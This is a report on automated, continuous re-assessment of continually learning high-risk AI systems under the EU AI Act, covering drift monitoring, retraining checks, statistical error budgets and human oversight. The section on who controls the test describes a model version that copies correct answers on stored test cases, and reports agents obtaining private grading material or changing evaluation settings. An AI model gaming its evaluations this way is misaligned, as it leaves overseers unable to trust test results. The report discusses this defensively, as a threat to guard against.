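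Ad hoc checks mainly shorten the wait before a new version is examined. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* puts the usual gap between traditional audits at six to twelve months. With a yearly audit, a faulty version released at a random moment would stay in use for six months on average before an auditor examined it. A check triggered by the release can take place the same day. Changes outside the system need a different trigger because they don't come with a release. When the pandemic changed what Instacart's customers bought, only monitoring of the incoming data or the results could have raised an alarm.

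A fixed schedule is still useful because alarms respond only to what somebody thought to monitor. A full run every quarter tests the requirements that no alarm covers and can reveal an alarm that has stopped working.

Continually learning systems fit this scheme badly. The insulin pump has no releases, so the most important trigger never occurs. Besides checking weekly snapshots, its provider could give the model a fixed set of glucose readings every day and start a full check whenever the recommended doses differ from those of the assessed baseline by more than a set amount. Either way, the provider would have to measure each pump separately. Knoblauch and Großmann report a similar difficulty with federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data, and warn that distributing the measurements can burden users heavily.

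A failed check can also lead to another. In the specification's other fictional example, software compares a retailer's recent sales data with the data used to train its forecasting model. The drift index is 0.27 and has been above the limit of 0.20 for three days. The status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)", and the provider has eight days to retrain the model on recent data. The new model then needs its own check.

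Labelling a high-risk system "non-conformant" after a drift alarm could trigger the duty of immediate correction under Article 20 of the AI Act. A drift alarm alone does not prove a breach, since the system may still perform well on the new data. But a provider whose own software has applied that label will find it awkward to argue that it had no reason for concern. A separate label for alarms about data, such as "under investigation", would be better.

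### One retraining of a CV-ranking system

Suppose a provider sells a CV-ranking system to employers and assesses it under internal control. Every day, software compares recent applicants with those in the training data on features such as work experience.

In the training data, 30% of applicants had less than three years of experience, 40% had three to five years and 30% had six or more. Several customers then open graduate programmes, and the shares become 55%, 25% and 20%. The usual measure of such a shift is the population stability index (PSI). For each group, the software multiplies the change in its share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, and then adds up the results:

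PSI = 0.25 × ln(0.55 ÷ 0.30) − 0.15 × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.40) − 0.10 × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.30) ≈ 0.15 + 0.07 + 0.04 = 0.26

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means a stable population and one above 0.25 means major drift. The value here exceeds the provider's limit of 0.20, so the alarm goes off. The index is fast because it uses only the applicants' data and doesn't require judging who was a good candidate, but it cannot show whether the rankings have become worse. The provider's staff investigate and decide to retrain the model on the past six months of applications.

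The software records the new version's parameters, training data and settings, and runs the tests in the control file. The specification does not make clear whether the software must do this before customers receive the version, though customers are protected only if it does.

| Check | Threshold | Assessed baseline | New version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with expert recruiters on which of two CVs is stronger | At least 90%, and at most 2 points below the baseline | 92% | 93% | Pass |
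| Share of women shortlisted ÷ share of men shortlisted | At least 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.76 | Fail |
| Rankings with a complete log entry | 100% | 100% | 100% | Pass |

The new version agrees with the recruiters slightly more often than the baseline. But it shortlists 19% of women and 25% of men, a ratio of 0.76. The software blocks the release and reports the failure, but can't identify the cause. An engineer finds that the model now marks down gaps in employment, which are more common among women, and retrains it without that information. The retrained version agrees with the recruiters 92% of the time, has a ratio of 0.86, and passes.

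A member of staff reviews the report, records the status and releases the version. The daily and weekly checks then continue on real applicants. This system has no certificate, but if it had one, the report would go to the certification body, which could keep the certificate in force or suspend it.

The table would look just as reassuring if the recruiters who judged the test CVs shared a prejudice, because the software treats their judgement as the correct answer. It would also be weaker evidence if the provider had reused the same test CVs for dozens of earlier versions.

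### Which requirements software can check

*Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025) treats the Act's obligations as things to break down into elements that someone can test, verify or document. The proportions vary widely across Articles 9 to 15. For the CV-ranking system they would look roughly like this:

| Requirement | Automation | What software can check | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
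| Logs (Article 12) | Largely | Whether every ranking has a complete entry with the model version | Which events are worth recording |
| Accuracy (15) | Largely | The error rate on labelled cases, against the declared figure | Whether the labels are right |
| Robustness and cybersecurity (15) | In part | Whether rankings survive typing errors, odd layouts and known attacks | Which further disturbances and attacks to expect |
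| Data quality and bias (10) | In part | Missing values, group sizes, differences in outcome between groups | Which groups to compare, and which differences are unjustified |
| Technical documentation (11) | In part | Whether each section exists and describes the current version | Whether the explanations are true and sufficient |
| Information for deployers (13) | In part | Whether the declared accuracy matches the latest measurement | Whether a recruiter would understand it |
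| Risk management (9) | Hardly | Whether each listed risk has a recent test result | Whether the list is complete and the remaining risk acceptable |
| Human oversight (14) | Hardly | Whether the stop function works, and how often recruiters overrule a ranking | Whether recruiters could recognise a bad ranking |

Bias is an example of a requirement whose assessment can be only partly automated. Knoblauch and Großmann include fairness in their initial set of metrics and define it as a model's capability to correct biased tendencies. Someone must choose a formula and the groups to compare before software can measure this. The software can then do the calculation in seconds and repeat it for every version.

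Someone has to decide whether a risk is acceptable, such as a 1% chance of overlooking a qualified applicant, and a better formula would not change that. The ETSI specification leaves these decisions to named risk owners with the authority to accept risks. It offers no specific guidance on human oversight, and Article 14, which covers that subject, is not among the AI Act articles it lists as supported by the method.

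Knoblauch and Großmann acknowledge that automating an assessment means reducing some aspects of it. The risk for a provider is that weekly reports cover the top half of the table in great detail while nobody reassesses the bottom half after the first assessment.

### Who runs the software and who answers for the result

In every variant of the procedure, the provider installs the tools, supplies the data and oversees the cycles. The variants differ in who judges the report.

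In self-assessment, the provider is also the auditor. It reviews its own report, records the status and announces it. ETSI still requires the auditor to be independent and objective, and relies on clear roles, measured evidence and openness about the process to achieve this. These measures do not make the auditor independent of the provider.

In third-party assessment, an outside body receives the report and the evidence, reaches its own conclusion and usually issues the statement of conformity. Where applicable, it must also verify or formally accept the provider's list of requirements and thresholds. Reviewing the thresholds is the most valuable thing an outsider can add, since anyone can check whether a measurement meets a threshold. In Knoblauch and Großmann's earlier design, the auditor compared the measurements with the thresholds, away from the provider's premises. The specification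 instead has the provider oversee this comparison, which gives the outside body more reason to inspect the raw evidence.

The provider and the outside body can also connect their computers, so that the body's software reads the evidence and updates the status without anyone opening the report. ETSI envisages a "living certificate" that software can renew or revoke. The provider is then liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for running the decision rules correctly and impartially.

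This division does not settle who is to blame if the threshold was too lenient from the start. If the evidence was genuine and the software worked, both sides have done their part, even if the system harmed people. Under the AI Act, the provider is responsible, because it must ensure that its system complies, whatever a technical specification says.

### Its place in the legal procedure

ETSI's (2026) launch statement described the specification as supporting the duty of post-market monitoring. The specification itself goes a little further but does not replace the legal procedure. It presents the method as a proposed way to meet the Act's intent, though the Act does not mandate the method. In the legal process it describes, the automated results go into the technical documentation and the quality management system. An auditor evaluates them in the conformity assessment under Article 43,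 and the provider then draws up its declaration of conformity.

ETSI uses "conformity assessment" for any process of determining whether a system meets specified requirements, including a company's internal rules. In this sense, a "conformant" status is a test result and has no legal effect of its own. *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026) goes further, claiming that the method yields a "continuously valid declaration of conformity". Software can keep the evidence behind a declaration up to date, but the Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, however recent the evidence is.

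The specification does not mention substantial modification. The CV-ranking provider's report shows that the retrained model met the thresholds, but not whether the retraining required a new conformity assessment. If the provider described the retraining and its limits in the first assessment, the report is good evidence that the provider kept to that plan. If the provider did not describe them, it may need a new assessment even though the model passed every test.

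Under internal control, the new assessment would be less burdensome because the provider carries it out itself and could reuse the automated report when examining the technical documentation. The provider would still have to verify its quality management system and confirm that its development process matches the documentation.

### Pilots, tools and results

The best-documented trial of the method involved no AI. Knoblauch and Großmann describe an EU project in which software checked two cloud services for exchanging sensitive personal data between banks and regulators. The software collected evidence from each service and compared it with a selection of security requirements, and the certifying body for the pilot then issued a certificate. The trial showed that the technical process from collecting evidence to issuing a certificate can work. Cloud security is a favourable case, though,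 because a program can directly check whether encryption is on but not whether a ranking is fair.

For machine learning, the two researchers built a technical demonstration and planned a pilot on image recognition for maintaining energy infrastructure. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025) applied the method to a system that answers questions about medical images. The paper used part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices from the IG-NB, an association of German notified bodies, to illustrate how one might evaluate such a system.

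There appear to be no published figures from trials on AI systems for how many harmful updates these checks catch, how many good ones they block, or how much time or money they save compared with a human assessment. Much of what is known comes from Fraunhofer FOKUS, which helped write the specification, employs the researchers who developed the method, and offers consulting to companies that want to use it.

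Setting up the checks takes considerable work. According to *Continuous certification for MLOps*, a description of the Fraunhofer service by the European research programme ITEA, the customer has to define the scope, build or adapt the measurement tools, secure the data transfers, provide enough computing power and work with an auditor who reviews the set-up.

Knogin sells software that it says implements the whole procedure and starts a check after a deployment, a drift alarm, a security incident or a drop in accuracy. The company advertises proof of quality "without manual effort", but Knoblauch listed the need for manual assessment among the method's limitations.

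## Can automated tests be trusted when the system changes again and again?

The CV-ranking example involved one check of one retrained version. A provider that retrains weekly runs 52 such checks a year, and a method that is sound for a single check can fail badly over a long series. Most of the evidence on this comes from simulations. According to the review *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, real-world updates to clinical prediction models had mostly been one-off as of 2022, so there were few real series to study.

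### Many tests, some mistakes

The sample-size calculation for the disease-detection system allowed a 2.5% chance of passing a version that is exactly 2 points worse than the old one. Suppose that all 52 weekly versions are exactly this bad and that the provider tests each on new cases. The chance that at least one of them passes is

1 − 0.975⁵² ≈ 0.73

This is a worst case. If only five of the 52 versions are this bad, the chance is 12%. The test also almost never passes a version that is 4 points worse, so the bad versions that do pass are mostly just over the limit. One such mistake does little harm, but several in a row can add up.

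The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each weekly test may then pass a version that is just barely unacceptable only 0.048% of the time. This raises the critical value in the sample-size formula from 1.96 to 3.30, and the number of positive cases needed per version from about 3,500 to about 7,700. With paired tests and 4% disagreement, the number needed rises from 785 to about 1,700.

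The Bonferroni correction requires the provider to know the number of tests in advance, but a system that keeps learning has no last update. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) solves this by giving each update a smaller share of the error budget. The second update gets a quarter of the first one's share, the third a ninth, and so on, and the shares never add up to more than the total, however many updates there are. Under this rule, the number of positive cases required keeps growing, but more and more slowly. For the disease test with a total error budget of 2.5%, it is about 4,100 for the first update, 12,300 for the 52nd and 17,000 for the 520th, after ten years.

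The three researchers tested the method on two AI agents that carry out statistical analyses. One decided whether a test drug reaches the bloodstream as the reference drug does, and the other decided whether a shopping app should launch a new feature. A language model proposed one update in each of ten rounds, and the permitted rate of false positive decisions was 5%. When every update went live unchecked, the rate reached 9.8% for the first agent and 18.3% for the second. With the shrinking budget, it stayed at or below 4.5%, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that an ideal selection of valid updates would have given.

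A gate that accepted any update with a proven gain in power did worst, with a false positive rate of up to 81.7% for the second agent. Some updates increased power by making the agent report positive results too readily, and the gate did not measure this.

The researchers could simulate as many test datasets as they liked, because the design of a simulated drug study determines the right answer. Nobody can simulate tumours or careers with the same confidence, so providers of diagnostic or hiring systems would have to collect the extra test cases.

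### Small losses that add up

A system can also get much worse over a series of updates even if every test gives the right answer. If each version may be up to 2 points worse than its predecessor, ten permitted updates can lower the score by 20 points. Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for the same build-up of losses across successive drugs, each shown to be not much worse than the one before.

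Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated bio-creep in diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people whom the system correctly clears), with a margin of 5 points for each. In one simulation, a manufacturer proposed 200 versions. Each version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated from version to version. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then switched between worsening and improving every ten rounds.

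| Rule for approving an update | Final sensitivity, proposals slowly worsening | Final sensitivity, proposals rising and falling |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, a rule that compared each version only with the previously approved one approved about nine updates, and sensitivity fell by 7 points. Comparing each version with the original, assessed version prevented that loss. But this rule failed in the second simulation, where the original was weak, because later versions could lose much of what earlier updates had gained and still beat it. Only the strictest rule, which required a candidate to be acceptable against every version approved so far, did well in both simulations.

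The strict rule has an error budget that limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window (15 rounds in the simulations). Tests free up budget as they leave the window. A variant also returns budget when a version proves better than the current benchmark.

Testing updates before release can delay improvements. In a third simulation, a model improved steadily as its training data grew. Its sensitivity ended at 95% or 96% under every updating rule, but the average over the whole period was 82.5% under the strict rule, 84.0% when each version had to match only the previous one, and 92.2% when every update went through unchecked. Without updates, sensitivity would have stayed at 57.4%.

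The policies performed badly when conditions changed so fast that the better of two models kept switching. The strict rule then ended at 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. The simulated proposals were worse than the current version on average, which made the test harsh, but drift is one of the main reasons for retraining a model. The follow-up paper *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) states that the earlier guarantees hold only while the data keep the same distribution. Feng and colleagues doubted that full automation was the answer. No policy they studied could control errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly, so they suggested that human experts do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

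Later systems have kept a fixed reference. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, built software that approves updates to medical AI, refers them to clinicians or rejects them. They tested it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version had a sensitivity of 72.3%, and the software allowed a fall of 1.5 points. A later version, retrained on contaminated data, reached 70.2%. This was above the fixed floor of 66%, but the software sent the version to clinical review because sensitivity had fallen by 2.1 points.

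In the next round, however, the software approved a version with a sensitivity of 69.7%, lower than that of the version it had just held back. Sensitivity had also varied between 72.3% and 75.3% with ordinary retraining on data from a single hospital, so a fall of 2.1 points is hard to tell from normal variation. The researchers call their thresholds illustrative. Their experiment shows that the software can follow its rules, but a provider would still have to choose rules that separate real losses from noise.

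Fibresolve, a device for diagnosing a scarring disease of the lungs, combines both comparisons. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the manufacturer updated it under a plan that the US regulator had approved with the original device. The updated version had to meet the original device's statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity, which guards against bio-creep. It also had to be non-inferior to the previous version in subgroups of patients, which protects improvements made since the original.

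### Using the same test cases again

Since fresh test cases are expensive, providers are tempted to test every version on the same ones. But each result influences the next version. Engineers keep changes that raise the score and drop those that lower it, and after dozens of rounds the model fits the peculiarities of those cases.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, including FDA scientists, simulated a developer who deliberately exploits the reuse of test data. The starting model was already the best possible, so all 50 modifications were worse. The developer tested them on the same 100 cases without correcting for repeated testing, and in 75% of the simulations at least one of them passed. According to the tests, performance had risen by at least 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it had actually fallen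 by 0.025 on average.

The remedy was to tell the developer only whether each version was approved or denied. The possible sequences of answers then form a branching tree, and the tester can correct for every branch. Plain Bonferroni correction is very strict, because 15 updates produce 32,767 possible tests. Feng and colleagues recycled the error allowance of each approved version into later tests. With 800 test cases and 15 mostly beneficial updates, plain Bonferroni approved two updates on average, recycling alone approved 4.5, and the best method approved 5.5. The best method required the developer to specify beforehand exactly how it would generate updates, and the method's statistical power increased the more closely the real updates followed that plan. A provider that describes its retraining in detail to qualify for the AI Act's exception could therefore also need fewer test cases.

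In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) let a language model propose up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, using the same test set throughout. Under the usual acceptance rules, up to 20.7% of accepted changes did not improve performance on separate data. Reporting only whether each change was accepted, and spreading the error budget over all possible histories, reduced that share to zero.

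Plain Bonferroni also produced no false approvals, but with 2,000 test cases it accepted only 1.3 updates per run and gained 2.4 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for the new method. Picking the best-looking candidate each round also gained 7.0 points, so its false approvals did little lasting harm in this task. They would matter more for a medical device, because patients are exposed to every intermediate version.

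Most false improvements are small. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) accepted every update that scored higher on validation data, then checked it on data set aside from the start. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were false improvements, meaning they were no better than the old model or were worse. Among gains of half a point or less, 38% to 64% were false, compared with at most 4% of gains above 2 points. The proposed remedy chooses updates using one set of data and judges them using another, and accepts an update only if a cautious estimate of its gain exceeds a minimum. This cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less.

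Evidence suggests that the danger is smaller in practice. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, cite an analysis of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting to reused test sets. One explanation is that developers react mainly to clear new records, so they learn little about the test cases. Allouah and Duchi prove that this protection can weaken when a test reports many criteria, because more versions can then be the best on at least one criterion. They leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development.

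This matters for automated re-assessment because its reports list many measurements for every version. In the CV-ranking example, the engineer needed that detail, since a bare "denied" would not have shown that the model shortlisted too few women. The provider could keep two sets of test cases, one that engineers may study freely and a locked one for which they see only the verdict.

Replacing the locked cases from time to time helps too, but it makes results harder to compare. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), all FDA scientists, give the example of a model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after an update. If the old model also scores 0.8 on the new test data, the update achieved nothing and the new cases were easier. They run both versions on the new data and call the difference in scores learning. They also run the new version on older test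 sets, giving recent sets more weight, to measure how much it has retained. In their simulations with X-ray images, the method could separate changes in the model from changes in the patients, though each test set contained only 300 patients.

### Answers that arrive late or come out wrong

An accuracy test needs the right answers, and for many high-risk systems these take months or years to arrive. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for early cancer whose developer checks its results against the diagnoses doctors make over the following 30 months. If the test were updated weekly, 130 newer versions would appear before all the answers for the first were in. Medical researchers call this delay ground truth lag, and *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* concludes that re-assessment in fields where it occurs has to proceed in stages.

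Staging means checking what can be checked immediately and confirming the result later. For systems that make risk decisions, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) proposes monitoring stand-ins for the true outcome until it is known. A bank, for instance, could track missed payments in the first three months while it waits a year to see who defaults.

Software can also compare incoming data with old data well. Afdideh and colleagues tested whether their drift score could distinguish one hospital's patients from another's. With batches of 500 or more, it always did, and it raised no false alarms on batches from the same hospital. But like the index in the CV-ranking example, the score uses only people's recorded features, so it would not change if the same symptoms came to indicate a different disease.

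Some answers are wrong because the system has influenced them. Suppose that 100 patients would develop sepsis without treatment and the system warns doctors about 90 of them. Treatment prevents the illness in half of those 90, so the hospital records 45 cases with a warning and ten without. Sensitivity calculated from these records is 45 out of 55, or 82%, although the system's true sensitivity is 90%.

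Comparisons with a new version are also distorted. Suppose the new version catches ten patients whom the old one missed, but misses ten whom the old one caught. The two versions are equally good, but half of the new version's ten misses disappear from the records because those patients were treated in time. The new version therefore appears to catch 50 of 55 cases, or 91%, and to beat the old one by 9 points. A non-inferiority margin of 2 points means little against an error of that size, and more data from the same hospital would not remove the error.

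The cleanest remedy is a small random sample in which the system does not affect the outcome. A bank can lend to a few applicants whom the model would have refused and see whether they repay. A hospital can't withhold sepsis warnings, so it needs experts to judge from the records whether a patient was becoming ill before treatment. Feng and colleagues warn that the true answer may be impossible to measure for the cancer test, because a result changes what patients and doctors do next.

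### Losses in small groups

If an update raises sensitivity by 1 point for 90% of patients and lowers it by 9 points for the other 10%, overall sensitivity stays the same. The test with about 3,500 positive cases therefore passes this update 80% of the time, as often as it passes a version with no changes.

Testing each group separately would reveal this only if the group is large enough. The provider can either require proof that the group has lost no more than 2 points or raise an alarm when the group's loss is statistically significant. The table shows how each test performs with 3,532 positive cases per version, separate samples and a sensitivity of 90% for the old version.

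| Group's share of patients | Positive cases in the group | Unchanged version passes the 2-point requirement | Alarm after a 4-point loss | Alarm after a 9-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1,766 | 51% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| One tenth | 353 | 14% | 37% | 93% |
| One hundredth | 35 | 5% | 7% | 19% |

When the group is small, requiring proof that performance has not dropped blocks nearly every good update, while relying on alarms lets most losses through. Providers under time pressure will prefer alarms, and it is easy to mistake the absence of an alarm for proof that nothing changed. China's medical-device regulator has a similar rule for whole systems. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, retraining on new data counts as a major change if performance differs significantly from the last registration. A manufacturer with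 a small test set will rarely find a significant difference.

Testing more groups makes an unchanged version more likely to fail. No Bonferroni correction is needed when a version must pass every group's test, but an unchanged version with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests passes all five only 33% of the time. To reduce these failures, providers can collect extra cases from small groups or pool results from several successive versions.

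Sunaryono summarises two further methods. One certifies a new model slice by slice and keeps the current model for slices where the evidence is insufficient. In the other, experts label only the cases on which the two models disagree, which reduces the labelling about 25-fold if the models disagree on 4% of cases.

How much loss is acceptable is a separate question. Afdideh and colleagues found that sensitivity differed by up to 12 points between age groups and between the sexes. They described these gaps as small, and none breached a fairness threshold, although their software allowed overall sensitivity to fall by only 1.5 points.

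### Tests that allow constant checking

Providers also want to monitor a version after its release, and frequent checks create the same problem as frequent tests. In Sun and colleagues' work on AI analysts, one proposed update would have checked a 14-day product experiment every day instead of once at the end. Daily checks raised the chance of launching a useless feature from the permitted 5% to 17%.

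Sequential tests solve this by treating monitoring as a series of bets, an approach that *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) applies to deployed models. Suppose a provider declares that its system is wrong in at most 10% of cases. A sceptic starts with €1 and bets against this on every case whose answer becomes known. Each error multiplies the sceptic's money by 2.8, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the bet is fair:

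0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

If the provider's claim is true, the sceptic cannot expect to get richer, and the chance of ever reaching €40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The method is useful because this limit holds however many cases are tested, so the provider can look after each case and stop whenever it likes without raising the risk of a false alarm.

The alarm comes sooner when the error rate rises more. If the true error rate jumps to 30%, the sceptic typically reaches €40 after about two dozen cases. At 12%, these bets lose money and will probably never raise the alarm. Smaller bets suited to such a slight increase take about 1,750 cases. Practical methods adjust the stake as the data come in. Sequential testing therefore allows frequent checks without raising the risk of a false alarm, but small increases in the error rate still take many cases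 to detect.

A bet can also be used to approve a new version. The sceptic bets against the claim that the version is unacceptable, and the provider releases it once the sceptic's money reaches €40. A clearly better version would need few cases. But each new version starts a new bet, so a long series of approvals still needs an error budget.

For systems that adapt without releases, *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends the method to a model that changes continuously. The test covers whichever version is running at each moment, so the provider doesn't have to start again after every change. This would suit the insulin pump better than weekly snapshots. The method also works without the right answers because it uses the model's own uncertainty instead, but it may therefore miss errors the model makes with confidence.

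In credit, a recession raises defaults for every bank, and a simple monitor would register the rise as a fault in the model. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) takes the number of defaults in each month as given and tests whether they fall on the loans the model rated risky.

### Who controls the test

All these methods assume that a system behaves in the test as it does in use. Sun and colleagues make this an explicit condition of their guarantee, requiring that a version be unable to tell simulated studies from real ones. They also describe a version that violates this condition by copying a sound method's answers on every stored test case and declaring a positive result on all other data. It would pass the test, but in use it would declare a positive result every time there was no real effect.

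An update can make a system worse in ways a test misses, even if nobody intends it. In one experiment, the test initially covered drug studies with 24, 36 or 48 volunteers. With randomly drawn study sizes added, the software rejected twelve updates that made more errors at sizes outside the original list. Four of the twelve left the analysis unchanged at the listed sizes, so the original test could not have caught them.

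Under internal control, the provider of a credit-scoring model assesses its own system, which is the main threat to independence. With general-purpose models, such as large language models that can also act as agents, the system itself may also distort the test results. Developers and outside evaluators reported in 2026 that leading models often suspect they are being tested, and that some agents obtained private grading material or changed an evaluation's settings. A good result from such a model is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave when it believes it is in real use.

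The provider should freeze each version before anyone draws the test cases, as Sun and colleagues do, and the draw should be random. The test software and the answers should be kept on computers that neither the system nor its engineers can reach, preferably under an outside body's control. The test cases should look like ordinary work, since a CV-ranking model, for example, could learn to treat test CVs differently if they all share one template.

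A system might still recognise the test in some other way, so the provider should also have people judge a random sample of the decisions in the system's logs. If the error rate in that sample is clearly higher than in the test, the test result no longer justifies keeping the version in use, whatever caused the difference.

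## Does the human-oversight requirement rule out fully automated assessment?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. It concerns the people who supervise the system at work and does not regulate who tests a new version, so its wording does not support a general ban on automated re-assessment of a system that keeps learning. Some infer such a ban because nobody oversees a check that no person runs or reads. Article 14 does limit what a provider can do with an automated result, because a version that passes every test may still leave the people supervising it unable to do so effectively.

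### What overseers must be able to do

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. A provider can build oversight measures into the product, such as a stop button, or specify measures for the deployer, such as a second reading of rejected applications. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The Act's definition of AI treats adaptiveness as separate from autonomy, so continued learning requires more oversight only if it adds to the risk.

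Article 14 then lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples below apply them to the CV-ranking system.

| The overseer must be able to | Example: a recruiter | What an unannounced update can do |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it misbehaves | She knows that it ranks career changers too low | The weakness may now affect a different group |
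| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | She reads some CVs before she looks at their rank | Months of good results make her less likely to check the new version |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 70 usually means a suitable candidate | A score of 70 may now mean something else |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | She shortlists someone whom the system ranked low | She still can, but no longer knows which rankings to doubt |
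| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She switches it off and reads the CVs herself | She can stop the new version, but Article 14 gives her no power to restore the old one |

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system and, if it has reason to believe that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, suspend that use and inform the provider and the authorities. Otherwise it may organise oversight as it likes. A patient who wears the insulin pump at home has none of these duties, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Unless a clinic counts as the deployer, oversight of the pump depends on what the provider built into it.

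Remote biometric identification, such as software that searches camera footage for a face, is subject to a stricter rule. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have each verified it separately. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the double check disproportionate. Even then, police who search recorded footage for a suspect may never base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the software's output.

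The double check still works unusually well when the model changes, because two officers can compare the photographs themselves, whichever version proposed the match. They will catch false matches, but they never see the people a worse version failed to find.

How much the general rule demands depends on the word "effectively". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, because oversight must be effective, a provider cannot meet the requirement just by printing a warning about automation bias in the manual. It must also examine whether the warning worked, even though its literal duty is only to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. They would extend the duty to deployers, although Article 26 does not mention it, because deployers control workload and training, which also influence the bias.

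Enforcing the human-oversight requirement would be difficult because one bad decision does not prove automation bias, and repeating the work as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of oversight, including what information people received and how quickly they decided. If their reading is right, an update that makes a system more accurate can still put it in breach of Article 14.

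### Three jobs that people confuse

Arguments about "the human" in automated re-assessment often run together three people with different employers and different knowledge.

Articles 14 and 26 are about the overseer, such as a recruiter, loan officer or doctor. This person works for the deployer, sees the system's outputs one by one, and usually knows nothing about the provider's tests.

The second person, the release manager, works for the provider and decides whether a changed version is good enough for customers. Automated release takes over this decision. Article 16, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, makes the provider responsible for the system's compliance. Article 17 requires procedures for managing modifications and a framework setting out the responsibilities of management and staff. Someone must therefore answer for how the provider releases updates,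 but neither article requires a person to approve each update.

The independent assessor works for a notified body, and assessment under internal control involves no such assessor. *Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI* (Micklitz and Sartor, 2024) describes notified bodies as quasi-enforcement authorities. Once a notified body has exhausted other means of verifying compliance, it can obtain access even to the trained model and its parameters on a reasoned request.

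The Act's wording reflects these differences. Articles 14 and 26 require "natural persons", the legal term for human beings. Annex VI requires an organisation, the provider, to verify and examine, and Annex VII requires another, the notified body, to assess. Article 31 obliges notified bodies to have qualified staff permanently available, so the legislators expected people to do the work there, but they did not assign particular tests to them. Where they wanted a person to confirm a particular result, as with biometric matches, they said so and specified how many people were needed.

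The overseer and the release manager also apply different standards. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a hiring system's provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. Release software with that threshold would report a failure, but the overseer may still judge the selection fair. The group is so small that selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 100%. The provider's figure does not bind the overseer, because she has to protect the applicants' fundamental rights, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed statistics. By the same reasoning, she need not accept a selection with a ratio of 85% if she has grounds to think it discriminatory.

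### When nobody knows what the system now does

Suppose that software tests each weekly version of the CV-ranking system, finds it within the limits and installs it for customers overnight. No release manager reads the report, and because the system is under internal control, no assessor does either. Only the recruiter is left to exercise judgement, and nobody has told her that the system changed. She can still override or stop it, but she learned when to do so from an earlier version. She keeps correcting for career changers, whom the system now ranks properly, and misses the group it has begun to rank too low. Her employer can produce her training certificate and job description, but her supervision has become nominal. This can happen even if the testing software makes no mistakes and every version is better on average than the one before.

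In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use the term for cases where even expert users cannot tell why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Users need to understand the change well enough to judge how far to rely on the new output, but they do not need a complete causal explanation. They may lack this understanding because nobody recorded the change, or because the record is in a file they never see or is too long or technical to read in the time they have.

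The paper's example is a system for emergency stroke care, which reads brain scans and patient data and recommends treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialist centre or waiting. After eight months of use, the hospitals upgrade their scanner software. The provider retrains the model on recent cases, and its overall performance improves slightly. The update is within the limits of the original assessment and does not count as a substantial modification. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms, and its recommendations for borderline cases switch between treatment and transfer more often.

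Four days later, a junior doctor who doesn't know about the update keeps under observation a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can prove that the system stayed within its limits, and the hospital can prove that it trained its staff when it introduced the system, but neither can show that the doctor knew how the system's behaviour had changed.

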